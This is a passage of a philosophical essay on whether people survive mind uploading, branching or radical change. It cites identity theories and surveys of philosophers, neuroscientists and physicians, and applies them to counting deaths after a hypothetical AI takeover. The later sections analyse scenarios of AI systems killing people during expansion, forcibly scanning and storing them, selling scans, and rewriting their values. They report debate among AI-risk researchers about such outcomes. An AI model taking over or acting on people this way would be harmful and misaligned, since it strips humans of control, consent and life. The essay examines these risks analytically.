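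They argue that instantaneous replacement and scan-and-copy differ only in distance. After scan-and-copy, the new brain starts up across the room instead of inside the skull, but even inside the skull, each device sits roughly 10 to 100 microns from the neuron it replaces. Anyone who thinks distance matters has to say how far is too far, or else hold that a nearby replica is more truly the original person than an identical one further away.

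Wiley and Koene treat speed in the same way. Replacing a brain in 100 days would require replacing 10,000 neurons every second, and doing it in one day would require a million. If slow replacement preserves the person and instant replacement doesn't, there must be some speed in between at which the person stops surviving, even though the finished brain is the same at every speed. They see no good place to set that limit. They conclude only that either all the procedures preserve the person or none does, so a reader could accept their conclusion and decide that gradual replacement kills the person slowly.

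They hope for the better outcome, partly because a song remains the same song however many recordings there are. But while a song loses nothing when one of two recordings burns, an upload that is deleted may lose everything, even if the other remains.

In 2012, the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider objected that an uploaded person would have to jump from the skull to the computer, whereas ordinary things move through the places in between. Wiley and Koene answer that gradual replacement also involves jumps, and that over billions of neurons the tiny distances add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. But adding up the distances doesn't show how far the person moved. If a thousand people in a crowd each take a one-metre step forward, the crowd has moved one metre, not a kilometre. Wiley and Koene's better answer is that minds have no location, so they don't need a path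 to travel along. That won't satisfy anyone who thinks a person is a brain or an animal.

Olson doubted that anyone believed people could survive gradual uploading but not the all-at-once kind. Clas Weber has since defended that position in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025). He points out that whether an ordinary object survives can depend on how fast its parts are replaced. A car remains the same car if its owner replaces one worn part after another. If mechanics throw out every part in one day and build the same model from new ones, the result is a different car.

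Weber argues that speed matters because of what he calls immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones. During gradual replacement, each new part joins a working brain that keeps itself going through the change. In sudden replacement, little or nothing of the old brain is left to do this. An identical result doesn't make up for the missing causal connection. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled and someone rebuilt it perfectly, the new statue would be a replica.

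This gives a reason to treat the two procedures differently, and it weakens Wiley and Koene's argument, which relies heavily on the end products being the same. Weber still has to accept unclear cases at speeds between slow and instant, but cars have unclear cases too, and nobody concludes that replacing a tyre is the same as replacing the car. His argument assumes that people persist in roughly the way that cars and statues do. Someone who thinks a person is more like a song can reject that assumption.

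Pigliucci objects that if uploading by scan could leave the original person unharmed, it produces a duplicate, and destroying the original does not turn the duplicate into the original. Wiley and Koene reply that tiny devices could also copy a brain neuron by neuron and leave it intact, so if the mere possibility of a duplicate rules out survival, it rules it out for gradual replacement as well.

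### When one person becomes two

Ray Kurzweil, a prominent believer in uploading, has wondered what would happen if someone copied his pattern. "Am I the original and/or the copy?" he asks in a passage that Nautilus quotes. Logic rules out "and". Let Ann enter a scanner that destroys her brain and starts two uploads, B and C. If she survives as both, then:

Ann = B and Ann = C, so B = C

But B and C are distinct, since a technician can delete one and leave the other running. So Ann can't be both. She can't be just one of them either, because both came from her in exactly the same way and nothing could make her B rather than C. She therefore appears to be neither. Olson adds that making B involves the same steps whether or not anybody makes C. If those steps don't move Ann into a computer when there are two uploads, it is hard to see how they could when there is one.

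The same problem arises if the scan leaves the original alive. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the upload DigiDave. BioDave goes home to Dave's house and friends, and most people would say that he is Dave and that DigiDave is someone new. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it would be odd if killing BioDave turned DigiDave into Dave.

Something similar happens to some embryos. About one early embryo in 200 splits into identical twins, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre explains in a discussion of uploading. Neither twin is numerically identical with the original embryo. The centre answers "Yes, and also no" to the question of whether that embryo survived.

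Some psychological theorists respond that continuity preserves a person only if exactly one later person has it. On this view, Ann would survive if one upload were made but not if two were. Olson finds this arbitrary, since the second upload has no effect on the first. The view also has a bizarre consequence. If Martians secretly scanned his brain and started an upload, two people would be continuous with him, so he would cease to exist in the middle of a sentence and someone else with his body and memories would finish it.

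Under the closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, which avoids this problem. BioDave is Dave because he has the original body, and DigiDave can be Dave only if there is no BioDave. This fits many people's intuitions, but it means a person's survival can depend on events somewhere else. If an upload of Ann is running in one city and a technician in another city starts an equally good one, Ann no longer survives as the first upload, although nothing about it has changed.

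David Lewis offered another solution in 1976: there had been two people all along. B and C shared a body and a life until the scan, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they part. Nobody becomes two people, so the contradiction disappears. But the number of people who entered the scanner then depends on what happened afterwards. Lewis softened this by counting people who share everything at a given time as one for everyday purposes, which gives one Ann before the scan and two people afterwards. Even so, when Ann said "I hope I like it in there", she would have been speaking for two people, only one of whom might get their wish.

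Parfit accepted that identity fails when a person branches, but denied that this is anything to fear. In his best-known case, surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a different body. If only one transplant had worked, the man would have survived. Both work, and he can't be identical with two different people. Yet a second success hardly seems as bad for him as death, because each of the two people has everything that would have counted as his survival if the other had not existed. What matters to the man has therefore continued without identity.

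Chalmers thinks this is the best reply for an optimist about uploading. Wiley and Koene recommend a similar view, that one mind splits into several descendants with equal claims to be its continuation. An article for Carboncopies applies this idea to scans that leave the brain unharmed and rejects the common view that only the original body keeps the person's identity. *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* (2025) also concludes that the possibility of several uploads does not defeat the hope of a digital afterlife.

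Equal claims are harder to accept in practice. DigiDave and BioDave would both remember buying the house and marrying Dave's wife. On Parfit's argument, each has what matters in survival, but that doesn't settle who gets the house. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that treating people as patterns makes it easier to explain how someone could become a posthuman, but harder to explain why they should want to survive as one, which is a difficulty for people who want to upload in order to live on. In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, Olson (2022) questions whether transferring information could move anyone to a computer, but also asks whether uploading might be just as good for us even if it couldn't.

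Olson uses a story to show that treating identity as unimportant has serious consequences. Two societies have the same scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before he died. The British society wants a replica to answer questions about his work, because it thinks the real man has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself back, to attract visitors. They run the same data in the same way, so it is hard to see how one could get the man and the other a copy. Parfit's followers can say that the difference between the man and a copy doesn't matter. In that case, the British society's choice of a replica doesn't spare anyone suffering, because the replica will find the questioning just as painful as Wittgenstein would have.

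Olson does not think these puzzles are the basic problem with uploading, because they also apply to the teleporters in *Star Trek*, which rebuild people out of flesh and blood. But they do affect how many deaths we count. Suppose an AI system scans a woman without harming her, then kills her a week later while her upload keeps running. On the organism view, she dies once, when the AI system kills her. Under a strict ban on branching, she dies at the scan, and the AI system kills a different person a week later. On Parfit's view, most of what matters about her continues, and the main loss is the week that the upload doesn't remember.

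### What philosophers and the public think

The PhilPapers survey of October and November 2020 asked professional philosophers about these questions. Of the 7,685 people invited, 1,785 (23%) completed it. The percentages below count everyone who accepted or leaned towards a view, and exclude those who skipped the question or didn't know enough about it.

| Question | Answers | Approximate number who answered |
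|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading, with a digital emulation replacing the brain | survival 27.5%, death 54.2%, other 18.4% | 1,016 |
| Teletransporter that uses new matter | survival 35.2%, death 40.1%, other 24.8% | 1,575 |
| Personal identity | psychological view 43.7%, biological view 19.1%, further-fact view 14.9%, other 26.6% | 1,613 |

About twice as many philosophers considered uploading death (551) as survival (279), even though the psychological view, which is the most favorable to uploading, was by far the most popular theory of identity. Some of its supporters may think that psychological continuity preserves a person only when it has its normal cause, and others may doubt that an upload would be conscious. Fewer philosophers considered the teletransporter death, and it builds a living brain, so doubts about machine consciousness don't apply. In the same survey, 39.2% thought that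 some future AI systems would be conscious and 26.8% rejected the idea. Doubts about machine consciousness could explain much of the gap between the uploading and teletransporter answers, though the three questions were put to different numbers of people.

A philosopher's theory of personal identity doesn't determine whether they think a person would survive teletransportation. Chalmers gives a breakdown from the 2009 survey, which had 931 respondents. Among supporters of the psychological view, 67% considered teletransportation survival and 22% considered it death. Among supporters of the biological view, 12% considered it survival and 70% death. Those who believed in a further fact were more evenly divided, at 33% and 47%, as one would expect, since their theory doesn't imply either answer.

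For someone with no view of their own, the 2020 result is some evidence that uploading would kill the person, and a good reason not to treat survival as the default. It doesn't mean the probability of death is 54%. The question didn't specify whether the replacement was gradual or sudden, and the survey counted people who leaned towards an answer the same as people who were certain. Only about 300 respondents were assigned the uploading question at random. The rest had volunteered for extra questions, so they may have been unusually interested in such puzzles. It also isn't clear that philosophers as a group move towards the truth over time, and the organisers didn't claim that their results were a guide to the truth.

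Opinion might also change for reasons that have little to do with whether people actually survive uploading. Chalmers expects most people to believe that uploading is survival once they have friends and relatives who have uploaded gradually and behave as they always did. He may well be right about this, but the uploads would behave the same way if the original people had died.

Experiments with the public have mostly used living copies instead of uploads. In *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, De Freitas and Rips (2024) asked online participants to imagine that scientists had made a perfect copy of their brain and body. In the first experiment, which had 350 participants, when the original stayed alive and the story was told from the outside, 87% said that the original was them and 13% said that both were. When the scientists killed the original before the copy woke up, most participants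 did not think they would live on as the copy. Only 11% chose the copy, and another 13% chose both.

In a second experiment, De Freitas and Rips added a few sentences describing what it was like to wake up in the copy's body with the feeling of having just been in the old one. The share of participants choosing the copy rose to 29% and the share choosing both rose to 32%, so the total who identified with the copy went from 24% to 61%, although the procedure was the same. The description came close to telling participants the answer, since it said that they felt they were now in the copy's body. But the increase also suggests that the way a survey presents uploading could greatly affect its results.

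In a third experiment, with 176 participants, the scientists in the scenario brought the original back to life. The share of participants choosing the copy fell from 32% to 16%, much as the closest-continuer theory would predict. But of those who had first chosen the copy, 41% switched to "both" and only 23% to the original.

People were readier to accept two survivors when neither had a better claim. In an earlier study by Weaver and Turri, a man called Derek stepped into a teletransporter and came out on two planets, where one copy hugged his wife and the other hugged his mother. When participants were asked who had done the hugging, 70% said Derek in both cases. De Freitas and Rips tried a similar story and asked one group who was Derek and another who could get into bed with his wife. Most people in each group answered "both" (62% and 57%). De Freitas and Rips think people do not picture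 one person as two, because participants in another experiment said they could not imagine two points of view at once. They may be right, but the drop from 62% to 57% is small, and many participants may have used "Derek" for anyone who carries on his life, which is close to what Parfit thought we should care about. In *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike and colleagues, 2020), most people who imagined splitting into two copies divided $100,000 evenly between them.

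Judgments about less exotic cases are also weaker than philosophers tend to assume. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* describes an earlier study by Nichols and Bruno in which doctors moved a patient's brain into a new body. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants' average agreement that the patient survived was 5.95 if the memories and character were preserved and 4.09 if they weren't. The paper's own experiments, the first of which had 733 participants, suggest that people need very little continuity to judge that someone has survived.

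Research on uploading itself has focused on whether people approve of it. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* gave 1,007 people a story in which tiny robots replace a researcher's neurons one by one before his body collapses. Those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their lives mattered were the least likely to approve. The study can't show whether participants thought the researcher had survived, because the story ends with him waking up inside the computer. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* found that a growing number of people would upload if their body were dying. A dying person might reasonably accept even a small chance of survival, so their willingness to upload does not mean they expect it to work.

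## Is a stored or copied brain scan a survivor?

Arguments about whether a person survives uploading usually assume that the upload runs. An AI system that had taken over might scan everyone's brain and leave the scans in storage, run them a billion years later, or run each one many times. These cases matter to the estimates because keeping people as data may take the fewest resources of any way to keep them, so an AI system that cared about them only slightly might plausibly do it. It is also the kind of survival that people are most likely to dispute.

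### The cost of keeping people

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, expects that if AI systems held all power and had no reason to keep humans alive, their industrial expansion would kill everyone as a side effect, perhaps by boiling the oceans. To avoid this, the AI systems would have to slow down while they moved people into shelters. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Any delay puts some distant galaxies permanently out of reach, but he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually use. Building shelters would take fewer resources than leaving the Earth habitable, and keeping people only as uploads would take fewer still, perhaps a trillionth of the total.

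Paul Christiano had made a similar argument in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more than that to protect the environment or respect gods they don't believe in.

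Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would offer them something in return. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motivation would not be enough, because the AI systems might be too impatient to accept any delay, might be racing one another, or might never get round to such a small priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that a slight motivation exists and is enough.

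One commenter on Redwood Research's notes objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends all their money on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI system could slightly prefer a universe with humans in it and still choose the galaxy every time. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI system gives up a tiny share of what it has, however much that is. He thought even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The 70% figure depends heavily on AI systems caring in this way, and his evidence for it comes mostly from humans.

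Another commenter argued that even a slightly caring AI system would not keep people in their bodies. By a rough calculation, the matter needed to keep one person comfortable could perform about 10³⁹ operations in a second, as many as all of today's computers would perform in about three billion years. Greenblatt thought an AI system might respect what people actually wanted, as humans might if they met aliens who wanted to stay on their own planet.

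Greenblatt also argued that keeping people alive in their bodies would not take many more resources than uploading them. In either case, the main loss would come from the delay while AI systems round people up to shelter or scan them, and he thought the two delays would be similar. This is hard to reconcile with the thousandfold difference between a billionth and a trillionth in his notes, unless shelters need far less than the billionth he gives as an upper limit. If the difference is small, an AI system with any respect for people's wishes has little reason to upload those who object. He therefore expected that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would not change his numbers much.

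The commenter Greenblatt was answering expected uploads to be much more common. The commenter argued that scans could be sold to more kinds of buyer than living people could, and that an AI system with good enough records could rebuild the solar system later if a customer wanted it. On this view, whether most of humanity had died could depend on whether scans count as survivors. Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, or do something similarly bad to them, from about 25% to perhaps 35%. He said uncertainty about what counts as extinction accounted for much of the change in his views.

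### Soares's reply

Soares, who posts as So8res, replied that the notes relied on the hopes that an AI system might care a little and that it might make backups of people and sell them to aliens. He thought any weak preference about humans would probably become distorted, and that the people who exist now would be unlikely to satisfy it best. In a reply to Christiano under his earlier essay, he had compared this with humans who wanted to preserve nature but also to end the suffering of wild animals, and who might change nature so much that the result was only a facsimile. In Soares's view, an AI system that replaced humanity with an improved facsimile would have killed us.

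He thought the sale of backups was too specific an outcome to be very likely, and expected most versions of it to include a step that most people would call death. He wrote that the word "death" becomes unclear if aliens buy several copies of someone, distort the person's mind before restoring it, or first run the copy in a zoo billions of years from now. He called the topic a tangent. He said the cases were "exotic enough and death-flavored enough" to leave out of a warning about the basic danger, though he was happy to acknowledge them when asked.

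The objection about a deathlike step is convincing for destructive scans, but it doesn't apply to everything Greenblatt described. Aliens could also pay an AI system to leave living people alone, and people in a shelter wouldn't have gone through anything like death. Soares replies that this possibility is unlikely.

### Four things that could happen to a scan

Suppose an AI system destroys a man's brain to make an accurate scan of it, and that an upload made from the scan would be conscious. The three counting rules give these results:

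| What happens to the scan | Biological rule | Continuity rule | Consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever runs it | dead | dead | dead, unless he knowingly agreed to permanent storage |
| Someone first runs it a billion years later | dead | alive once it runs | alive if he gave informed consent to the wait or would accept it on reflection |
| Someone runs it many times | dead | alive, unless survival requires exactly one continuer | alive if he gave informed consent to the copying or would accept it on reflection |
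| Someone alters it and then runs it | dead | alive if the changes are small enough | alive if he gave informed consent to the changes or would accept them on reflection |

A scan that nobody runs doesn't think or remember, so the person's psychology doesn't continue. Greenblatt agreed in the comments that uploads paused forever count as dead. He added that running some of them would take so few resources that an AI system with any motive to do so probably would.

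Nobody can tell from a stored scan whether it will ever run. Two identical scans could be stored for a thousand years before someone starts one and erases the other. Greenblatt's 300-year limit on extinction doesn't solve this problem. If everyone's body is dead and everyone's scan is still in storage when the period ends, whether those people survived seems to depend on what the AI system does in year 301 or year one million.

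A long pause alone is not a strong reason to deny that someone has survived. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the electrical activity in their brains stops, and the patients wake with their memories and personalities largely intact. But they wake in the same brain, so the comparison is persuasive only to people who already accept that a mind can move to a computer. Under the consent rule, the length of the pause could matter a great deal. A man might agree to sleep for ten years to reach a cure but prefer death to waking among strangers a billion years after everyone he loved had died.

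Running a scan many times raises the problem of branching and complicates the count of survivors. If an AI system scans 1,000 people and runs ten copies of each, 10,000 minds are running, but an estimate of deaths has to count the original people, of whom at most 1,000 have survived. If nine copies of a man live well and the tenth belongs to a cruel owner, the nine would probably accept what happened and the tenth would not. The consent rule doesn't specify whose judgment decides whether the original man died.

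Editing a brain scan can make the person's later approval worthless as evidence, just as rewiring a living brain can. The consent rule would have to use the person's judgment from before the edit. An unaltered copy could provide that judgment, but only if someone had kept one and was willing to run it.

### Whether warnings should mention stored scans

In May 2024, MIRI published its plan for persuading governments to stop advanced AI development. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024), who managed MIRI's communications, wrote that policymakers had to understand that building misaligned AI systems smarter than humans "will kill everyone, including their children". Duleba also promised that MIRI would tell the truth as it saw it, even when that was undiplomatic.

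In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Greenblatt objected to the claim that AI will kill literally everyone. He put the chance of that happening after an AI takeover at under 50%, though he thought there was a substantial chance of at least a billion deaths. He also doubted that MIRI's leaders believed the claim literally, because they had mentioned that people might be stored and sold to aliens. Another participant argued that anyone who makes the claim should be ready to defend it exactly as stated, and that MIRI would otherwise drive away reasonable allies.

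Duleba replied that the idea of aliens buying brain scans would not reassure audiences, and that explaining it would waste "weirdness points", meaning people's limited patience for strange ideas. A critic pointed out that the strategy itself included rejecting advice to save up credibility and avoid seeming weird.

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, thought most reasonable people would see little difference between everyone being killed and a few people being kept as scans that might suffer arbitrary cruelties. Oliver Habryka disagreed, because Greenblatt had a much better outcome in mind, in which humans might get a solar system or two and live decent lives. Sotala may well be right about mistreated scans, but that would not show that the outcome Greenblatt had in mind is little different from everyone being killed.

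Greenblatt and a member of MIRI's staff disagreed less about scans than about how likely AI was to leave some humans biologically alive. Greenblatt thought it was fine to speak of AI "killing literally everyone" even if it kept some people as scans and sold them to aliens, provided the caveat appeared in some places. The staff member wrote that MIRI would not be comfortable with the phrase if it thought AI systems were likely to leave a few humans biologically alive. They gave about a 50% chance that an AI system would not store brain data for long. If it did store the data for trade, they gave less than a 1% chance that the trade would lead to a flourishing human civilisation.

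Soares had faced a similar complaint under his own essay, where a commenter compared unqualified warnings of death to climate activists' false claims that missing an emissions target would soon kill every human. Soares answered that most people profess to believe in an afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it. This is a good defence of leaving out stored scans, since the listener would still lose their body, home and ordinary life, but it would not excuse leaving out a likely future in which people lived on in shelters. Soares agreed that he should not say humanity will die if he means that it will be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he considered that outcome improbable.

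Nobody in these discussions had measured public opinion. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes proposed an online poll. Another bet that many people, especially religious people who hope their souls will live on, would fear being uploaded and traded to aliens more than dying.

### Information-theoretic death

The MIRI staff member contrasted people who are biologically alive with people who are "information-theoretically revivable". The second idea comes from brain preservation, in which technicians store the brains of people who have just died in the hope that future technology can revive them. In 1992, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed the definition of death that this idea relies on. In *Information-Theoretic Death*, he wrote that someone is dead if the structures that encode their memory and personality are "so disrupted that it is no longer possible in principle to recover them".

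Merkle's example is a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. It stops working, but the pattern on its disk may survive, and with enough effort someone could repair the machine with its memory intact. Burning the disk and stirring the ashes would destroy the information permanently, and cremation does the same to a brain. A patient whose heart has stopped can therefore be clinically and legally dead without being dead in Merkle's sense, which requires that no possible technology, present or future, could recover the person.

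If an AI system took over, accurately scanned eight billion people, destroyed their bodies and stored the scans without running them, nobody would be dead by Merkle's criterion. If it erased the scans a million years later, everyone would die then, although nobody had had a thought in the meantime. Under the continuity rule, people whose scans never ran would have died when the AI system destroyed their brains.

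The criterion is more useful for deciding whether a loss is final. A doctor who knows that a patient's memories are recoverable has a reason not to cremate the brain, and someone who finds a vault of human scans after a takeover has a reason not to wipe it. But being recoverable is different from being alive. Merkle also assumes that a sufficiently detailed digital description can fully capture a mind, as an audio file captures a piece of music. Anyone who thinks a person is an organism will deny that saving the description saves the person.

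### What neuroscientists and physicians expect

Brain preservation makes sense only if long-term memory depends on lasting physical structure. The cooled surgical patients are part of the evidence that it does. *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) adds evidence from avalanche survivors who recovered after long periods without blood flow to the brain. Short-term memories are more likely to be lost. In an experiment described in *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), worms kept behaviours they had learned before researchers froze and revived them. But these worms have only about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain, and no independent group has repeated the result.

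In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The response rates were only 12.1% and 7.3% respectively, and 230 of the 312 finished the survey.

The researchers asked respondents to imagine that technicians had successfully preserved an animal's brain with chemical fixatives and extreme cold, and to estimate the probability that the brain would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median was 30% among memory specialists and 50% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

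Recovering some memories is much less than recovering a person, so the survey also asked whether someone could in theory build an emulation that "accurately reproduces the long-term memory behavior of the original brain". The median answer was 40% if researchers had a complete map of the brain but recordings of brain activity only from other members of the species, and 62% if they also had recordings from that individual's own brain cells. The higher figure is more relevant to an AI system that scans living people, since it could record their brain activity first.

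*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports an October 2025 online survey of 334 US physicians, made up of 150 primary care doctors and 184 specialists in other fields. The physicians read about an elderly patient who was preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest, with the brain intact down to the synapses and the distribution of key molecules. They then estimated how probable it was that the brain still held "a significant amount" of the information behind the patient's memories and personality, enough that some future technology might revive the patient.

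The median estimate of the probability that enough information remained for revival to be possible was 25.5%. People sometimes shorten this to a 25% chance of revival, but revival would also require someone to carry it out. When asked how plausible some form of revival was, 27.9% of the physicians called it somewhat or very plausible and 47.0% somewhat or very implausible. Those who knew more about preservation tended to give higher probabilities, either because knowledge made them more confident or because enthusiasts had read more about it. The research team is not neutral, since Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of preservation.

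Neither survey included a question about whether the revived or emulated individual would be the same one who had died. The questions for neuroscientists were about information and behaviour, and ten emulations made from one brain could all meet the standard equally well. A few physicians raised the problem themselves. In 23 of the group's 1,487 written comments, they questioned whether revival would restore consciousness or a continuous personal identity.

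The surveys therefore give only part of the probability that a scanned person survives. Suppose someone accepts the neuroscientists' 62% estimate for an emulation based on recordings from the individual, and keeps the earlier example's 30% chance that an upload would be both conscious and the original person. The chance of survival is then about 19%, even if the AI system runs the scan. Using the 40% estimate for an emulation made without those recordings lowers the chance of survival to 12%.

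## When does changing a person amount to ending them?

A woman of eighty may have almost none of the beliefs, tastes or ambitions she had at eight, and remember only a few afternoons from that year, but nobody thinks the girl died. If an AI system rewrote the woman's values overnight, so that she woke up indifferent to her children and devoted to the system's rule, many people would feel that someone else had taken her place, even though this change might be smaller than the one she had gone through since childhood.

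Anyone estimating deaths has to treat these two cases differently or explain why not. Redwood Research estimates an 8% chance of many deaths, and a 4% chance of extinction, from AI systems that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent, such as the forced changes of character that its definition counts as deaths.

### Direct links and chains of links

Parfit replaced identity with Relation R, which combines two relations that are easy to confuse. Psychological *connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same belief or desire. Connectedness is strong if there are at least half as many direct links over a day as there are over every day in the life of nearly every actual person. Psychological *continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

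A story that the philosopher Thomas Reid told in 1785 shows why Parfit's chains are needed. Schneider (2008) retells it in *Future Minds*. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, grows up to be an officer who captures a flag, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, while the general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If being the same person required a direct memory, the officer would be the boy and the general would be the officer, but the general would not be the boy. Parfit's chains avoid this contradiction because they link the general to the boy through the officer.

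Slow change can therefore preserve continuity while destroying connectedness. Suppose a woman keeps 99% of her direct links from each year to the next, and old and new links are equally likely to lapse. Then:

share of the original links left after *n* years = 0.99ⁿ

After 50 years she has about 61% of them, after 100 years 37%, and after 200 years 13%. If she keeps 97% each year instead, she has only 0.2% left after 200 years. In both cases the change is gradual, with no abrupt break in any single year.

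Parfit concludes that continuity, the chain of overlapping psychological connections, and the direct connections themselves both matter, and he knows of no argument that either matters more. To show why the chain alone is not enough, he imagines that in two days' time his only memories of his life will be of tomorrow. Each day would still overlap with the next, so the chain would be intact, but most people would deeply regret losing all their other memories. People also want some of their loves, aims and traits of character to last, and the chain could stay intact while all of these were replaced one after another.

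This explains why the continuity rule gave two totals for the town of 1,000 people. Those who chose radical changes to their minds could all be alive if survival requires only a chain of links to their earlier selves, but may be dead if it also requires enough direct links.

### From one person to Greta Garbo

Parfit's argument about how much change a person can survive begins with a case from Bernard Williams. A surgeon is going to cause you terrible pain, but will first remove your memories and give you the character and delusions of someone who thinks he is Napoleon. You would probably still dread the pain. Williams took this to suggest that you survive as long as your brain stays alive, whatever happens to your psychology.

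Parfit turns the operation into a range of cases. In the first, the surgeon flips one switch, which removes a few memories and adds a few of Napoleon's. In the second, the surgeon flips two, and so on until nothing of the original psychology is left. It is hard to believe that one more switch could make the difference between life and death, so you seem to survive every case, including the last.

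In a second range of cases, your psychology stays the same while scientists replace more and more of your cells with exact duplicates. At the far end, they destroy your body and build a replica from new matter. As with the gradual replacement of Dave's brain, no single step seems large enough to kill you. This range seems to show that you don't need your original body to survive, just as the first seems to show that you don't need psychological links.

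In the *combined spectrum*, body and mind change together. Scientists have a record of every cell in the body of the actress Greta Garbo at 30. In the mildest case, they replace a few of your cells with cells like hers, and you wake up with slightly different eyes, a few of her memories and a new enjoyment of acting. Further along, they replace more, until most of the body and mind are Garbo's. In the last case, they destroy your brain and body and make a replica of Garbo out of new matter.

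This time nobody can say that you survive every case, because nothing connects you with the woman at the end. If there must always be a yes-or-no answer, then at some point on the spectrum, replacing a few more cells and changing one more trait kills you. No experiment could find that point. The first person along the spectrum to wake up and deny being you might be wrong about who she was.

Parfit thinks a line like this would make sense only if people were souls or something else separate from their brains and experiences. In that case, surgeons might find that replacing cells made no difference to someone's psychology until a critical point, when all of it vanished. The evidence suggests instead that psychology depends on the brain and can be lost bit by bit. He therefore concludes that in the middle cases the question "Will that be me?" is empty. Once you knew which cells, memories and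 traits would carry over, there would be nothing else to find out, just as there is no hidden fact about whether nine grains of sand make a heap.

That conclusion allows survival to be a matter of degree, though Parfit does not think identity is. In an earlier paper, Parfit (1973) compared being the same person to being a relative. A distant cousin is a relative just as a parent is, but less closely related. Similarly, "the same person" may be a phrase that either applies or doesn't, while the links that make it apply can be many or few.

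Williams's case still makes this hard to accept. If someone will be in agony tomorrow, it seems that the person either will be me or won't. Parfit admits that the alternative is hard to believe, and argues only that an undiscoverable line is harder to believe. People also don't usually talk about survival as a matter of degree. Wiley and Koene point out that when surgeons remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, doctors and relatives say that the patient survived, never that the patient partly survived. They suggest that identity might come in degrees while survival does not. This fits the way people talk, but survival must still stop somewhere between you and Garbo, so the view still requires an undiscoverable line.

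In class notes from Pomona College, one student argued against drawing a line past which change ends a person, because most of us will cross it between infancy and old age almost anywhere we put it. Another student replied that Parfit's cases might be misleading because his operations are sudden, while ordinary change is gradual.

### Counting deaths when survival has degrees

Suppose an AI system alters 100 people, and each of them keeps 40% of what matters in survival. The number of deaths depends on the method of counting:

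| Method | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Someone who keeps less than half is dead | 100 |
| Someone who keeps less than a third is dead | 0 |
| Add up the fractions that people lost | 60 |
| There is a true line, equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100% | 60 expected, but really 0 or 100 |

A cut-off is easy to apply but can give absurd results. With a cut-off of 40%, an AI system that left eight billion people with 41% each would count as killing nobody, and one that left them with 39% would count as killing everyone. Parfit allows that we could draw a line for tidiness, but says it would be irrational to regard a case just above it as being as good as ordinary survival and a case just below it as being as bad as death.

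Adding up fractions avoids the jump, but the answer of 60 is misleading in a different way. The total is the same whether an AI system kills 60 people outright and leaves 40 untouched or alters all 100, even though in the second case nobody could identify 60 people who died.

The fractions also leave out which parts people lost. Parfit considers the view that keeping half of the usual links is half as good as survival, and rejects it as too crude. He imagines that hypnosis rids him of untidiness, laziness, a fear of flying, an addiction to nicotine and all memory of a wretched life. He would lose many links and be glad of it. But if only socialism and the music of Wagner gave his life meaning, losing those two might be nearly as bad as death, even if every other trait survived.

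Another difficulty is that ordinary life also breaks links. If we added up the lost fractions for children growing into adults, we would count hundreds of millions of deaths that nobody has mourned. A count of deaths from AI would therefore have to subtract the change that would have happened anyway. If the 100 people would have kept 70% of their links over the same period without the AI system, the system removed 30 percentage points from each person, and the total falls from 60 deaths to 30.

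For these reasons, reporting such people separately is better than converting them into a number of deaths. "An AI system altered 100 people, who each kept about 40% of their links to their earlier selves" gives the reader more information than any of the three totals.

### Whether enhancement would end the person who chose it

Philosophers have argued about similar cases in debates over human enhancement. In a 2008 essay, Bostrom defines a posthuman as someone whose health span, intellect or emotional capacity exceeds anything a current human could reach without new technology. He argues that becoming posthuman could be good for the person who does it, a stronger claim than that being posthuman is good.

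Bostrom illustrates the difference with a man called Joe Bloggs, who might agree that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his. It doesn't follow that turning into Haydn would be good for Bloggs, because he would have to lose all his memories, goals and skills on the way, and might not exist by the end. Bostrom thinks becoming posthuman need not be like this, since people could gain new abilities without giving up what they already have.

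In his view, the case for survival is strongest when the changes add to existing capacities without sacrificing any, when they come gradually, and when the person freely and competently chooses each step. The person should also still be able to use the old capacities, keep their memories and many of their basic desires and relationships, and be able to fit the change into their life story. He doesn't think all of these conditions are necessary. Growing up transforms people enormously, and we would consider it a misfortune for a child never to grow up. Any standard of identity strict enough to rule out surviving the change to posthuman would probably also rule out surviving the change from child to adult.

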